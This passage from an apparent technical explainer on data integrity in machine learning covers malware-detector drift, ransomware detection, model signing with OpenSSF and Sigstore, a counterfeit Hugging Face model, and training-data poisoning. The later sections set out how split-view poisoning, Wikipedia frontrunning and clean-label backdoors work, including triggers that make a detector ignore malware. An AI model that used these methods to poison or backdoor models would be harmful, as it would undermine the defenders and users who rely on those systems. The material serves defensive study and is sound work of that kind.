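Combining several kinds of evidence is another possible remedy. Kamol and colleagues trained one detector on the contents of an app's files, another on its behaviour in a sealed test environment, and a third on the structure of its function calls. The three usually agreed in 2014, but by 2024 they agreed less often than expected by chance. For LightGBM detectors, the best combination of evidence scored 47.9% on apps from 2018–2025, which was better than the 35.7% for the best single kind but still poor.

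An average can also hide a failure against one type of malware. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) reports tests with regular retraining on two-month blocks of data. Accuracy stayed near 98% for four malware families (groups of related programs) but dropped to 60% in the middle of the year for a family called Wacatac. The researchers tried several measures of drift, but none reliably predicted such drops across families, and correlations with the next change in accuracy were typically only about 0.2. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier work, likewise found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

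The evidence from Windows files is more encouraging over short periods. The EMBER2024 test files, which also include some for other systems, first appeared between one and twelve weeks after the training period ended. Joyce and colleagues' detector performed well on them, and they concluded that it could withstand several weeks of drift. The example detector's vendor retrains it every week, so it should lose little accuracy as familiar malware gradually changes.

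Joyce and colleagues tested a malware detector on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were absent from its training data, mixed with harmless files. The detector's average precision across thresholds was 0.899 on this mixture, compared with 0.997 on the full test. Some of the drop is due to the lower share of malware, which made up half of the full test but less than 1% of the mixture.

The other group was the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. The score fell to 0.572 when these were mixed with the same harmless files, although malware made up a larger share of this test than of the test with new families. Weekly retraining cannot quickly solve this problem if the labels come from the same antivirus products, because the vendor learns that a file is malicious only after those products detect it.

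### AI tools that look for corrupted data

Some security products use machine learning to scan a customer's backups, or monitor the traffic to a disk, for signs that ransomware has encrypted files. The claim that AI "ensures data integrity" is most literal for these tools, because they try to detect damage to data.

Many of them measure entropy, which is a way of expressing how random a file looks. If pᵢ is the share of a file's bytes that have the value *i*, the entropy is

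H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The sum runs over all 256 possible byte values. A file that repeats one value has an entropy of 0, and a file that uses all the values equally often has the maximum of 8 bits per byte. Encryption makes data look random, so an encrypted file scores close to 8. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) explains that compressed files do too, so entropy alone causes false alarms. Photographs, videos and ZIP archives are all compressed.

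**Rare damage produces mostly false alarms.** Suppose a company has 10,000,000 files in its backups and ransomware has corrupted 100 of them. An AI tool detects 99% of corrupted files and raises a false alarm on only 0.01% of healthy ones. The expected results are:

- true alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- missed files: 100 − 99 = 1
- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,000

The tool raises about 1,099 alarms, of which 9% are correct. Its overall accuracy is 99.99%, because it misjudges about 1,001 files in ten million. A tool that never raised an alarm would misjudge only the 100 corrupted files, so its accuracy would be higher, at 99.999%.

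Neglecting the rarity of what a test looks for is called the base-rate fallacy, a long-standing problem in intrusion detection that Pendlebury and colleagues also mention. In general, if a fraction *c* of the files are corrupted, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = cd / (cd + (1 − c)f)

The same tool looks much better when the damage is widespread:

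| Corrupted files | True alarms | False alarms | Missed files | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 999 | 100 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 99.9% |

Such a tool can warn convincingly of an attack that encrypts a tenth of the company's files. It is much less useful for finding a few damaged files, because staff would also have to check a thousand healthy ones. To make half the alarms in the first row correct, the vendor would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about one in 100,000.

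A hash check can't distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones. Suppose a company recorded every file's hash last night and keeps the list where an attacker can't edit it. Today employees have changed 50,000 files for work, and ransomware has corrupted 100 others. Comparing the new hashes with the list reveals all 50,100 changes but doesn't identify the 100 malicious ones, because an encrypted contract and a properly revised one both have new hashes.

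The two methods work better together. If the AI tool examines only the 50,100 changed files, it still finds 99 of the 100 corrupted ones but raises only about five false alarms instead of 1,000. This assumes that the false-alarm rate is the same for changed files as for all files. The rate for changed files may well be higher, because an employee who compresses a folder creates the kind of file that an entropy measure misclassifies. For archives that nobody is supposed to edit, the hash check is enough, since any change is suspicious.

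**Published accuracy figures depend on the test.** *On the Generalizability of Machine Learning-based Ransomware Detection in Block Storage* (Reategui, Pletka and Diamantopoulos, 2024) gives unusually detailed results for a detector of this kind. Pletka and Diamantopoulos work for IBM, which sells storage systems, and the team has built the detector into a commercially available storage system. The detector observes what the computer reads from and writes to the disk over a period of seconds, without opening files. From this it calculates 82 features, including the entropy of the written data and the size and disk location of each transfer.

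The main result is a median miss rate of 0.9% on NTFS, the usual Windows file system, and 1.95% on XFS, a Linux file system. Half of the results for each file system were at least as bad as its median. The team that designed the detector also tested it. Much of the attack data came from an emulator that imitates how ransomware reads and writes, although the researchers also ran real samples.

Reategui and colleagues also looked for conditions that made their models fail. They trained one on XFS disks that were about half full, then tested it on disks where they had repeatedly copied and deleted files to simulate aging. The model missed 26.15% of the ransomware activity, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Even that rate could be a burden, because a detector that checked one disk every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day, would raise about 43 false alarms daily.

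The same researchers showed that a detector's score on one test may not hold under other conditions. An earlier detector from another team had achieved an F1 score of 98% on NTFS. When Reategui and colleagues trained a model by the same method and tested it on two Linux file systems, it scored 74% and 70%. They then tested it on harmless activity that was not in its training data. It raised false alarms on 4.8% of the activity from a file-compression program, and on 39.4% and 93.3% of the activity from the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL, respectively. A company that bought such a detector for its PostgreSQL servers because of the 98% score would have to switch it off because of the false alarms.

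NIST advises that accuracy measurements should always come with a clearly defined, realistic test set and details of the method. In this case, the 98% was a fair result for the Windows setup, but a buyer with Linux servers would have needed a description of that setup to know that the figure might not apply to them.

**Attackers adapt to the detector.** Some ransomware defeats statistical checks by encrypting only small parts of each file, which is enough to make the file unusable. Kim, Hong and Mannan (2026) explain in *Rhea* that a short stretch of data contains too few bytes for a dependable measurement, so encrypted, compressed and ordinary data become hard to tell apart. Better training cannot fully overcome this problem.

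Kim and colleagues instead check whether a file still follows the rules of its format. A PDF or ZIP file has a strict internal structure, and even a little encryption usually breaks it. They report almost 100% detection for text, PDF, ZIP and Microsoft Office files, mostly in simulated attacks they designed. The system examines copies of the data on a separate server, which they assume the attacker cannot reach. It also needs the keys to any disk encryption the customer uses, and it cannot check files whose formats have no strict rules.

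Format checks, like the verification procedures in Clark and Wilson's model, test whether data are in a valid state. Both can miss false data when nobody compares the records with the outside world. If a criminal changes the bank account number on a supplier's invoice and saves the file normally, the file is still a valid PDF with ordinary entropy. A hash comparison would flag it along with every other file edited that day, but an employee would have to call the supplier to learn that the number was wrong.

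## Detecting changes to datasets and model files

A hash comparison works only if the list of correct hashes is genuine. An intruder who replaces the example detector's weights on the download server can usually replace a hash published next to them, and the customer's check will then pass. Signing the list prevents this, because the intruder would also need the vendor's private key.

In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

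### How a vendor signs a model and a customer checks it

Suppose a release of the example detector has three files: the weights, the program that extracts features, and a settings file containing the alert threshold. Under OMS, the steps are:

1. The vendor's signing program computes the hash of each file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest, in a fixed layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
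3. It signs the manifest, either with a private key that the vendor keeps or through Sigstore, a free public signing service.
4. If the vendor uses Sigstore, the program also records the signature in a public log.
5. The vendor publishes the manifest and signature as a separate file and leaves the model's own files as they were.
6. The customer's computer checks that the signature fits the manifest and comes from the expected signer. It then recomputes the hash of each file and loads the model only if all of them match.

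The vendor signs the whole release with one signature. If it signed each file separately, an attacker could combine this week's weights with last year's settings file, and both signatures would still be valid.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking a model's signature right after download and ideally again just before a program loads the model. Checking before loading matters because some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. Python's pickle format is the best-known example, and CoSAI suggests that an organisation might refuse pickle files even when their signatures are valid.

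**Sigstore replaces the long-lived signing key with an identity.** A vendor that keeps one key for years has to protect it all that time, because a thief who copies it can sign anything. With Sigstore, a person or an automated training job logs in as the signer through OpenID Connect, the system behind "sign in with Google" buttons. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity and expires soon after the model has been signed.

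The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record designed so that people can add entries but nobody can remove them. The signer receives proof that the log contains the entry. Customers can check the signature years later because the log entry shows that the signer signed while the certificate was still valid.

Such a log usually hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains:

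parent = H(left child, right child)

To prove that an entry is in a log of a million entries, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, which anyone can combine with the entry to recompute the log's final hash. If the operator alters or deletes an old entry, the final hash no longer matches the copies that other people have saved.

An insider who can log in as the company's training job can still sign a model. Sigstore's log only makes the signature visible, so someone at the company has to read the log and notice an unplanned release. Sigstore's announcement therefore goes too far in claiming that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name.

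In interviews for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), users most often praised Sigstore for being easy to use. They also valued the log and the short-lived keys, which spare them much of the work of distributing and replacing keys.

### What a valid signature proves

A successful check proves that the files are, byte for byte, the ones that the holder of a particular key or account signed. Any further conclusion depends on assumptions that the check cannot test:

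| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Only the signer can use the key or account | A thief signs altered weights, and customers accept them |
| The signer is honest | An employee signs a model that contains a backdoor |
| Nobody interfered with training or with the model before signing | The signature covers the altered model |
| The customer runs the check and names the right signer | The computer loads an altered or counterfeit model |

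CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, to shorten the time in which someone could alter an unsigned model. Neither signature helps if an intruder has already changed the labels that the training program reads.

CoSAI states that signing a model does not guarantee that it performs well. It also claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", but the paper offers no support for this. A signature could just as easily have the opposite effect, since it is good evidence that a vendor released a particular faulty model.

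**An old model can have a valid signature.** Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that a simple signature check accepts anything the signer has ever signed. An attacker who controls the download server can therefore keep sending customers an old release. A customer of the example detector could be running a model two years out of date even though every hash and signature is correct.

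To prevent this, the customer can require a particular version as well as a particular signer. It can also require an exact hash, but then someone has to supply a new hash through a safe channel every time the vendor retrains. A version rule may be hard to apply on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that publishers there did not use version labels consistently.

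Kliukovkin describes two other ways around a check. Someone with access to the customer's machine can alter the files after the check and before the model loads. An attacker can also delete the signature, which works if the customer's software only issues a warning when the signature is missing and then continues. Under his proposed design, the model does not start if the check cannot finish, but this lets anyone who can delete signatures stop the model from starting.

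Checking files adds little delay if the software hashes them as they download. Kliukovkin measured the delay for 140 GB of data, which is about the size of a language model with 70 billion weights and far larger than the example detector's weights. The download took 37 minutes. Computing hashes during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, but computing them afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read everything from disk again. He used a single machine with a fixed disk speed, so the second figure would vary on other machines.

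### Files that the signature leaves out

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign a model's weights but not the templates and settings that determine how a program uses them. The paper's attack works through those unsigned files. It fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user checks all of it when running the model.

The example detector could fail in the same way. If the vendor signs only the weights, an attacker can edit the settings file to set the alert threshold to 1, which no score can exceed. The detector will never raise another alert, and its weights will still pass the signature check.

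Language models pose a further problem because many people run quantised copies, which are compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits, for example about 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Usually somebody other than the developer makes the copy, and its hash does not match the one the developer signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that whoever made the copy can sign it too, but that this signature does not show that the copy came from the original model. To establish that, a checker has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same bytes.

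Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed copies. Of these, 198 contained a weights file. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used. Only 19 of the repositories' description pages gave the version of the compression software.

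Some of these copies can still be checked. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories that disclosed more than most, but could not reproduce any of the published 4-bit files from the descriptions alone. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. One of the details was a compiler setting that affects rounding. One value of this setting produced identical files on every platform they tested and made the model's text predictions only 0.06% worse by a standard measure. Publishers could therefore make such checks possible with little loss of model quality.

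### Adoption, and a counterfeit OpenAI model

The clearest example of routine signing is NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate for checking the signatures from the catalogue's own service. An attacker who took over that service might replace the models, signatures and certificate together, so a careful customer would obtain the certificate once and keep it.

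Google has tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, but then describes a prototype. In that design, the site signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. The signature can show which account uploaded the files, but if someone altered them on the author's computer beforehand, the site would sign the altered files.

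Fewer tools enforce the checks. Red Hat distributes one that can verify signatures before a model starts on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcement was still manual when servers download a model, and his proposal for KServe, a popular program for running models on Kubernetes, was still under review. By late 2026, a publisher could easily sign a model, but customers mostly had to arrange the check themselves.

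Downloading a model without checking who published it can be dangerous. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which attackers counterfeited OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. They copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script called loader.py or a companion file.

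Despite its name, the script's "_verify_checksum_integrity" function switched off the security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The malicious code was in the script and the programs it downloaded. HiddenLayer did not report any tampering with model weights.

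The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, believes the attackers inflated both numbers. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Hugging Face removed the repository, but the number of real victims is unknown.

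Hashes alone would not have helped, because users received exactly the files that the attackers had uploaded. The attackers could also change the malware by editing the command on the text-sharing site, which would have left the repository's hashes unchanged. A signature check would have exposed the counterfeit only if OpenAI had signed the real model and the user had required OpenAI's signature. The attackers could have signed their own files, which would have passed a check that accepted any valid signature. A user who ran the script before checking would already have been infected.

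### Signing datasets and recording how a model was built

A manifest can list training data as well as weights. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so the example detector's vendor would need 32 MB to store hashes for all 1,000,000 files. The vendor should also hash the labels and features, since an intruder could corrupt the next model by changing only those.

Because the label table changes every week, it is better to hash each row than the whole table. If 5,000 of last week's rows have changed, the vendor can compare them with the log of its label-correction program. If only 4,990 have a matching entry, someone has changed the other ten labels by another route. This comparison finds unauthorised changes but not wrong labels entered through the approved program.

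Dataset signing is less developed than model signing. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, named it as their project's next step, and the format published two months later can include datasets in a manifest. *Sentry* (2025) proposes authenticating datasets together with models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, suggest using Sigstore to let publishers prove properties of their training data.

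**Provenance records connect the steps.** Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. For each step, the vendor signs a statement that gives the hashes of what went in and what came out. For the example detector, the statements might cover:

| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Submitted files | List of file hashes |
| Labelling | List of file hashes, antivirus verdicts | Label table |
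| Feature extraction | Files, extraction program | Feature table |
| Training | Label table, feature table, training program, settings | Weights |
| Release | Weights, detector program, settings | Signed manifest |

The hash of each output should reappear as the hash of an input at a later step. If an intruder replaces the label table after the labelling step, the hash recorded at training will not match the one recorded at labelling, and the vendor will know that the table changed between those two steps.

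A bill of materials is a simpler document that lists a product's components. CoSAI mentions SPDX, an international standard for software bills of materials, and Liu and Tsai mention a machine learning version of another format, CycloneDX. These lists are most useful after something has gone wrong. If the vendor learns that one source supplied poisoned files, it can search its records for every release that used them.

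CoSAI separates claims about integrity (this model has this hash) from claims about provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and claims about properties, such as a test score. For all three, a signature shows only who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since. If a vendor signs a false statement about its training data, the signature is still valid. Proving that certain data produced certain weights requires other methods, which a later section covers.

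Provenance records can also leave out an input that affects the model. Some compression programs adjust their rounding according to how the model behaves on sample text. Liu and Tsai found that none of the provenance formats they examined required a record linking that text to the compressed model.

### When the data change after publication

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of how well hashes protect training data. It describes two ways to insert false content into datasets too large to inspect item by item. Published hashes stop one of these methods but have no effect on the other.

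The first attack, which Carlini and colleagues named split-view poisoning, targets collections of images with captions. The publishers often cannot distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so they publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. The person who compiled the list and the person who trains a model on it may therefore receive different images from the same address.

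An attacker can exploit this without breaking into a website. If the owner of a domain name, such as example.com, stops paying for it, the right to use it lapses and anyone can buy it. The new owner decides which image appears at each old address, but the caption in the published list stays the same.

To find expired domains, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from each of two data centres, once in May 2022 and once in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as available only if a registrar was offering it for sale. They then ranked the domains by the number of images each would provide per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

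New datasets were vulnerable too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that an attacker could already control 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for less than $1,000 in total. These domains had expired during the year or so that the dataset's makers spent collecting image addresses.

The attack matters only if people still download the images. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received. They returned an error to every visitor and did not poison anything. They applied a strict rule designed to exclude ordinary web traffic and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

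"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also reports tests of how poisoned images affect a model, using a separate copy of LAION-400M. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, chosen from web addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. This made the model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. The attacker did not need to write any captions, because the list already contained suitable ones.

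**Hashes stop split-view poisoning.** The publisher computes a hash h = H(x) of each image *x* when compiling the list. A user who later receives an image *x′* from the same address keeps it only if

H(x′) = h

An attacker who buys the domain cannot produce a different image with the same hash. This protection is complete if the publisher is honest and recorded the hash before the attack, and the user checks it. A publisher who adds hashes years later may record the hash of an image that an attacker has already substituted.

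Hash checks also reject harmless changes, and websites often make these, such as by resizing images or saving them in another format. Carlini and colleagues had the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection that Google researchers released in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A hash check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, although a search for signs of an attack found only a domain dealer showing advertisements.

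Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes because they give similar values to images that look alike. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. Using them would preserve more of the data but offer little protection, since an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

Two of the older collections in the study, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had cryptographic hashes, but their publishers did not supply a download program, so people wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular programs for each dataset and found that only one of the six verified the hashes. The publisher of a version of LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, supplied hashes of the web addresses and captions rather than the images, so users could not use them to check whether an image had changed.

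### When the original snapshot is false

The second attack, which Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning, targets datasets distributed as snapshots. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, and many developers train language models on these snapshots. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, so a false statement inserted at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot program will reach an article can insert the statement just beforehand.

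The timing is easy to predict. Wikipedia announces when each snapshot begins, and the program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. If it reached an article 6 hours and 10 minutes after starting last time, it will do so after about the same interval this time:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of article in last snapshot − start of last snapshot)

Most of these predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. The researchers allowed for another 30 minutes of uncertainty about when the program had reached each article in the past. An attacker could therefore time an edit to within about an hour of when the program reaches the article. About 32% of the corrections in Wikipedia's editing history came more than an hour after the edit they corrected.

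An attacker has to edit the article shortly before the program copies it for the snapshot. A later edit won't be included, and a volunteer may remove an earlier one before the article is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would enter the snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

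The researchers calculated these figures from past editing records because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia. The calculations don't account for limits on editing speed or bans on abusive accounts, so nobody could realistically poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, but most attackers would need far less than that.

A hash cannot reveal that an attacker planted a false statement in a Wikipedia snapshot. Wikipedia computes the hash after the statement has entered the snapshot, so every user who checks the download will find that it matches. Volunteers may have corrected the live article minutes later, but the snapshot keeps the false version permanently.

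The defences depend on timing instead. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could not tell when to edit a particular one. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism, so the researchers estimated that random ordering would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) from an edit at a random moment. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Volunteers reverse about 50% of the vandalism they eventually catch within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave about a fifth as much of that vandalism in the snapshot. Neither defence works against a false statement that volunteers fail to notice.

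The example detector's weekly training set is also a snapshot, and its labels may be wrong when the vendor records their hashes. Joyce and colleagues waited 30 days before accepting a label. Like Wikipedia's proposed delay, this allows time to correct mistakes, in this case those made by antivirus companies. The wait would not remove a correctly labelled file that an attacker submitted to mislead the next model.

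### What happened to the datasets

Carlini and colleagues told the publishers of all ten datasets about their findings. By the time they revised the paper in 2024, publishers had begun to release SHA-256 hashes of the images in six collections: Conceptual Captions 3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers noted that the original LAION-400M image files had not been saved, so the hashes for that dataset presumably describe a later download and can reveal only changes made after it.

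The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. The check is optional, so it protects only people who turn it on. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the revised paper does not report that Wikimedia changed how it makes snapshots.

Carlini and colleagues examined MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large collections released after their paper first appeared. None provided the recommended cryptographic hashes, and between 0.09% and 0.24% of the data in each came from domains that had already expired.

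## Poisoned data that arrive through permitted channels

Hashes and signatures reveal changes to data that have already been recorded. An attacker who uploads a file to an open submission service doesn't need to change anything afterwards. For example, in one of the five test cases for definitions of integrity, an attacker submits the harmless program with the unusual string, and the example detector's vendor stores it with the correct label "benign".

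From then on, every check succeeds. The file matches its hash, the signed manifest lists it, the provenance record correctly names the submission service as its source, and the signature on the finished weights is valid. Access controls don't block the file, because anyone may submit one. These records will still be accurate even if the string later makes the detector ignore ransomware.

The frontrunning attack on Wikipedia snapshots, described in the previous section, exploits the same weakness, since anyone may edit an article. To defend against such attacks, a vendor therefore has to examine what a model would learn from the data, or restrict whose data it uses.

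### What the attacker wants, and who sets the labels

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, describe poisoning as an optimisation problem. Let D be the honest training data, P the files that the attacker adds, and f the model that results from training on both. The attacker looks for the P that maximises

error(f, T)

where T is the set of files that the attacker wants the model to misjudge. The main types of poisoning differ in what T contains.

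If T is every file, the attacker is trying to lower the model's general accuracy until it is unusable. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and trace it to early research on spam filters. In one such attack, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. A filter that trained on these messages learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block real mail.

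If T is a single file or a few chosen ones, the attack is called targeted poisoning. A dishonest company might use it to make a detector flag a competitor's program. If T is every file that contains a trigger, the attack plants a backdoor, which the attacker can reuse by adding the trigger to new malware. In both cases the attacker wants the model to work normally on all other files, so that the vendor doesn't notice.

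Attacks also differ in whether the labels are wrong. An attacker who can alter labels may mark malware as benign. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls only the files, and someone else labels them correctly. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a realistic setting for clean-label attacks, because antivirus products supply the labels. They note that clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples than backdoors with altered labels.

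| Aim | With wrong labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lower general accuracy | Labels swapped at random | Spam filled with words from legitimate email |
| Misjudge one chosen item | Copies of a harmless app labelled "malicious" | Pictures altered so that the model confuses them with one chosen picture |
| Plant a backdoor | Pictures with a small added patch and a changed label | Harmless programs that contain the trigger |

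Random label changes are the crudest method. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, tested them on a public dataset of 216,352 Windows files. They trained eight simple detectors, then retrained them with 10% and 20% of the training labels swapped. On files kept out of training, the most accurate detector's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 86.6% with 10% swapped and to 82.2% with 20%. The results are uneven, and two detectors did better with 20% of the labels wrong than with 10%. This is partly because some detectors were poor before any poisoning, including one that scored 59.7%.

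An attacker would have to corrupt 100,000 labels to do the same to the example detector. The vendor would probably notice, because attacks on general accuracy raise the error rates it already measures. Targeted attacks and backdoors need far less poisoned data and leave those error rates almost unchanged.

### Backdoors planted with harmless files

In the best-known study of clean-label backdoors in malware detectors, Severi and colleagues assumed an attacker who submits harmless files to a public service and cannot influence the antivirus labels. They ran their main tests on an earlier version of EMBER2024, the original EMBER dataset, which has 600,000 labelled training files described by 2,351 features each.

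The trigger in these tests is a particular combination of feature values. Training on many harmless files with these values teaches the detector to treat the combination as a sign of safety. In a detector made of decision trees, for example, the algorithm can reduce its training errors by adding branches that check those features and give matching files a lower score. Malware with the same combination then gets the lower score too.

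The attack works best where there are few other files or the detector is unsure, because little other evidence counteracts the poisoned files. Severi and colleagues found suitable features with an explanation method, which estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a file's score.

With 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a trigger of eight feature values, the most effective version of the attack left the tree-based detector recognising less than 3% of the malware it had recognised before, once the trigger was added. With 1,500 files (0.25%), it recognised less than half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so the vendor's usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor. For the example detector, the same proportions would be 10,000 and 2,500 files.

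Those results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. In real programs, changing one feature may alter others or break the program. Severi and colleagues wrote a tool that could adjust 17 features in working Windows programs, and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files for each of two detectors. They could not add the trigger to some files, mostly because the files were already too large. The harmless files that received it kept their benign label, but only 61–66% of the altered malware still worked.

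The attack was also weaker when the attacker knew less. In one test, the attacker used the 17 features, had only a fifth of the training data and had no access to the detector. Detection of malware with the trigger fell by about 11% when 1% of the training set was poisoned, and by about 40% when 4% was. Even this attacker knew which features the detector used, which Severi and colleagues list as a limitation. A commercial vendor can keep its features secret, although many are easy to guess from the structure of executable files.

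The researchers also tested whether a vendor could filter out the poisoned files before training. They tried three methods:

- Clustering groups similar files and removes files from suspiciously tight groups.
- Spectral signatures find the main direction in which the harmless files vary and remove the 15% with the most extreme scores.
- An isolation forest looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest.

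They used two kinds of trigger, both limited to the 17 adjustable features. One was a combination of values that is rare in real software, and the other was a combination that many harmless programs already have. The table gives the results for the tree-based detector with 6,000 poisoned files.

| Trigger | Filter | Malware with trigger still detected | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed by mistake |
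|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combination | None | 55.8% | – | – |
| Rare combination | Clustering | 70.6% | 3,372 | 93,430 |
| Rare combination | Spectral signatures | 66.8% | 961 | 44,999 |
| Rare combination | Isolation forest | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| Common combination | None | 83.2% | – | – |
| Common combination | Clustering | 84.3% | 1,607 | 115,282 |
| Common combination | Spectral signatures | 79.3% | 328 | 45,000 |
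| Common combination | Isolation forest | 83.7% | 204 | 8,927 |

The isolation forest removed every poisoned file with the rare trigger, along with about two harmless files for each poisoned one. A vendor with plenty of data might accept that loss. But the filter succeeded only because the researchers gave it the 32 most important features, assuming an attacker would use those. When run on all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

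No filter worked against the common trigger, because the poisoned files resembled real software. That trigger also did less damage, since the detector still caught 83.2% of the malware that carried it. But attacks that are harder to filter may not always be weaker. When Severi and colleagues let the attacker change any feature, the same approach was very effective against a neural network.

Lan and colleagues list six other clean-label attacks on malware detectors, published between 2021 and 2025. In one of these, Jigsaw Puzzle, the trigger consists of pieces of code taken from harmless Android apps.

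Vassilev and colleagues report a theoretical reason filtering is hard. Without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally. Suppose one company's installer leaves the same unusual string in thousands of harmless programs. The example detector may learn to trust that string, and the vendor's data would look much the same if an attacker had planted it.

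An older filter, Reject On Negative Impact, does not depend on what poisoned files look like. It adds each new item to the training set and rejects the item if the model's accuracy falls. This suits attacks on general accuracy, such as the spam described above. It would probably miss Severi and colleagues' backdoor, since even 6,000 poisoned files together barely changed accuracy on ordinary files. Retraining the example detector once for each of a million files would also be impractical, although later methods need less computation.

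### Harmless apps that antivirus products call malicious

Severi and colleagues' attack relies on antivirus products labelling files correctly, whereas Lan and colleagues studied an attacker who causes those products to mislabel files. Many products recognise malware by comparing parts of a file with a list of known malicious content. Lan and colleagues added a small piece of known malware to harmless Android apps in a place where it would not run. The apps behaved as before, but antivirus products flagged them.

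The label "malicious" is correct if it means that the app contains a known malicious item, which the products did find. But the app is harmless to its user, and a detector that trains on it learns to associate the features of a harmless app with malware. The common programs for extracting features from Android apps ignore the part of the app that contained the addition, so the detector's training data would not include the item that caused the label.

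The researchers tested the labelling step on VirusTotal. They submitted 160 altered apps with a note saying they were for research, and on average 13 of 62 antivirus products flagged each one. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding malware, and no product flagged any of them. They then asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps, and it did.

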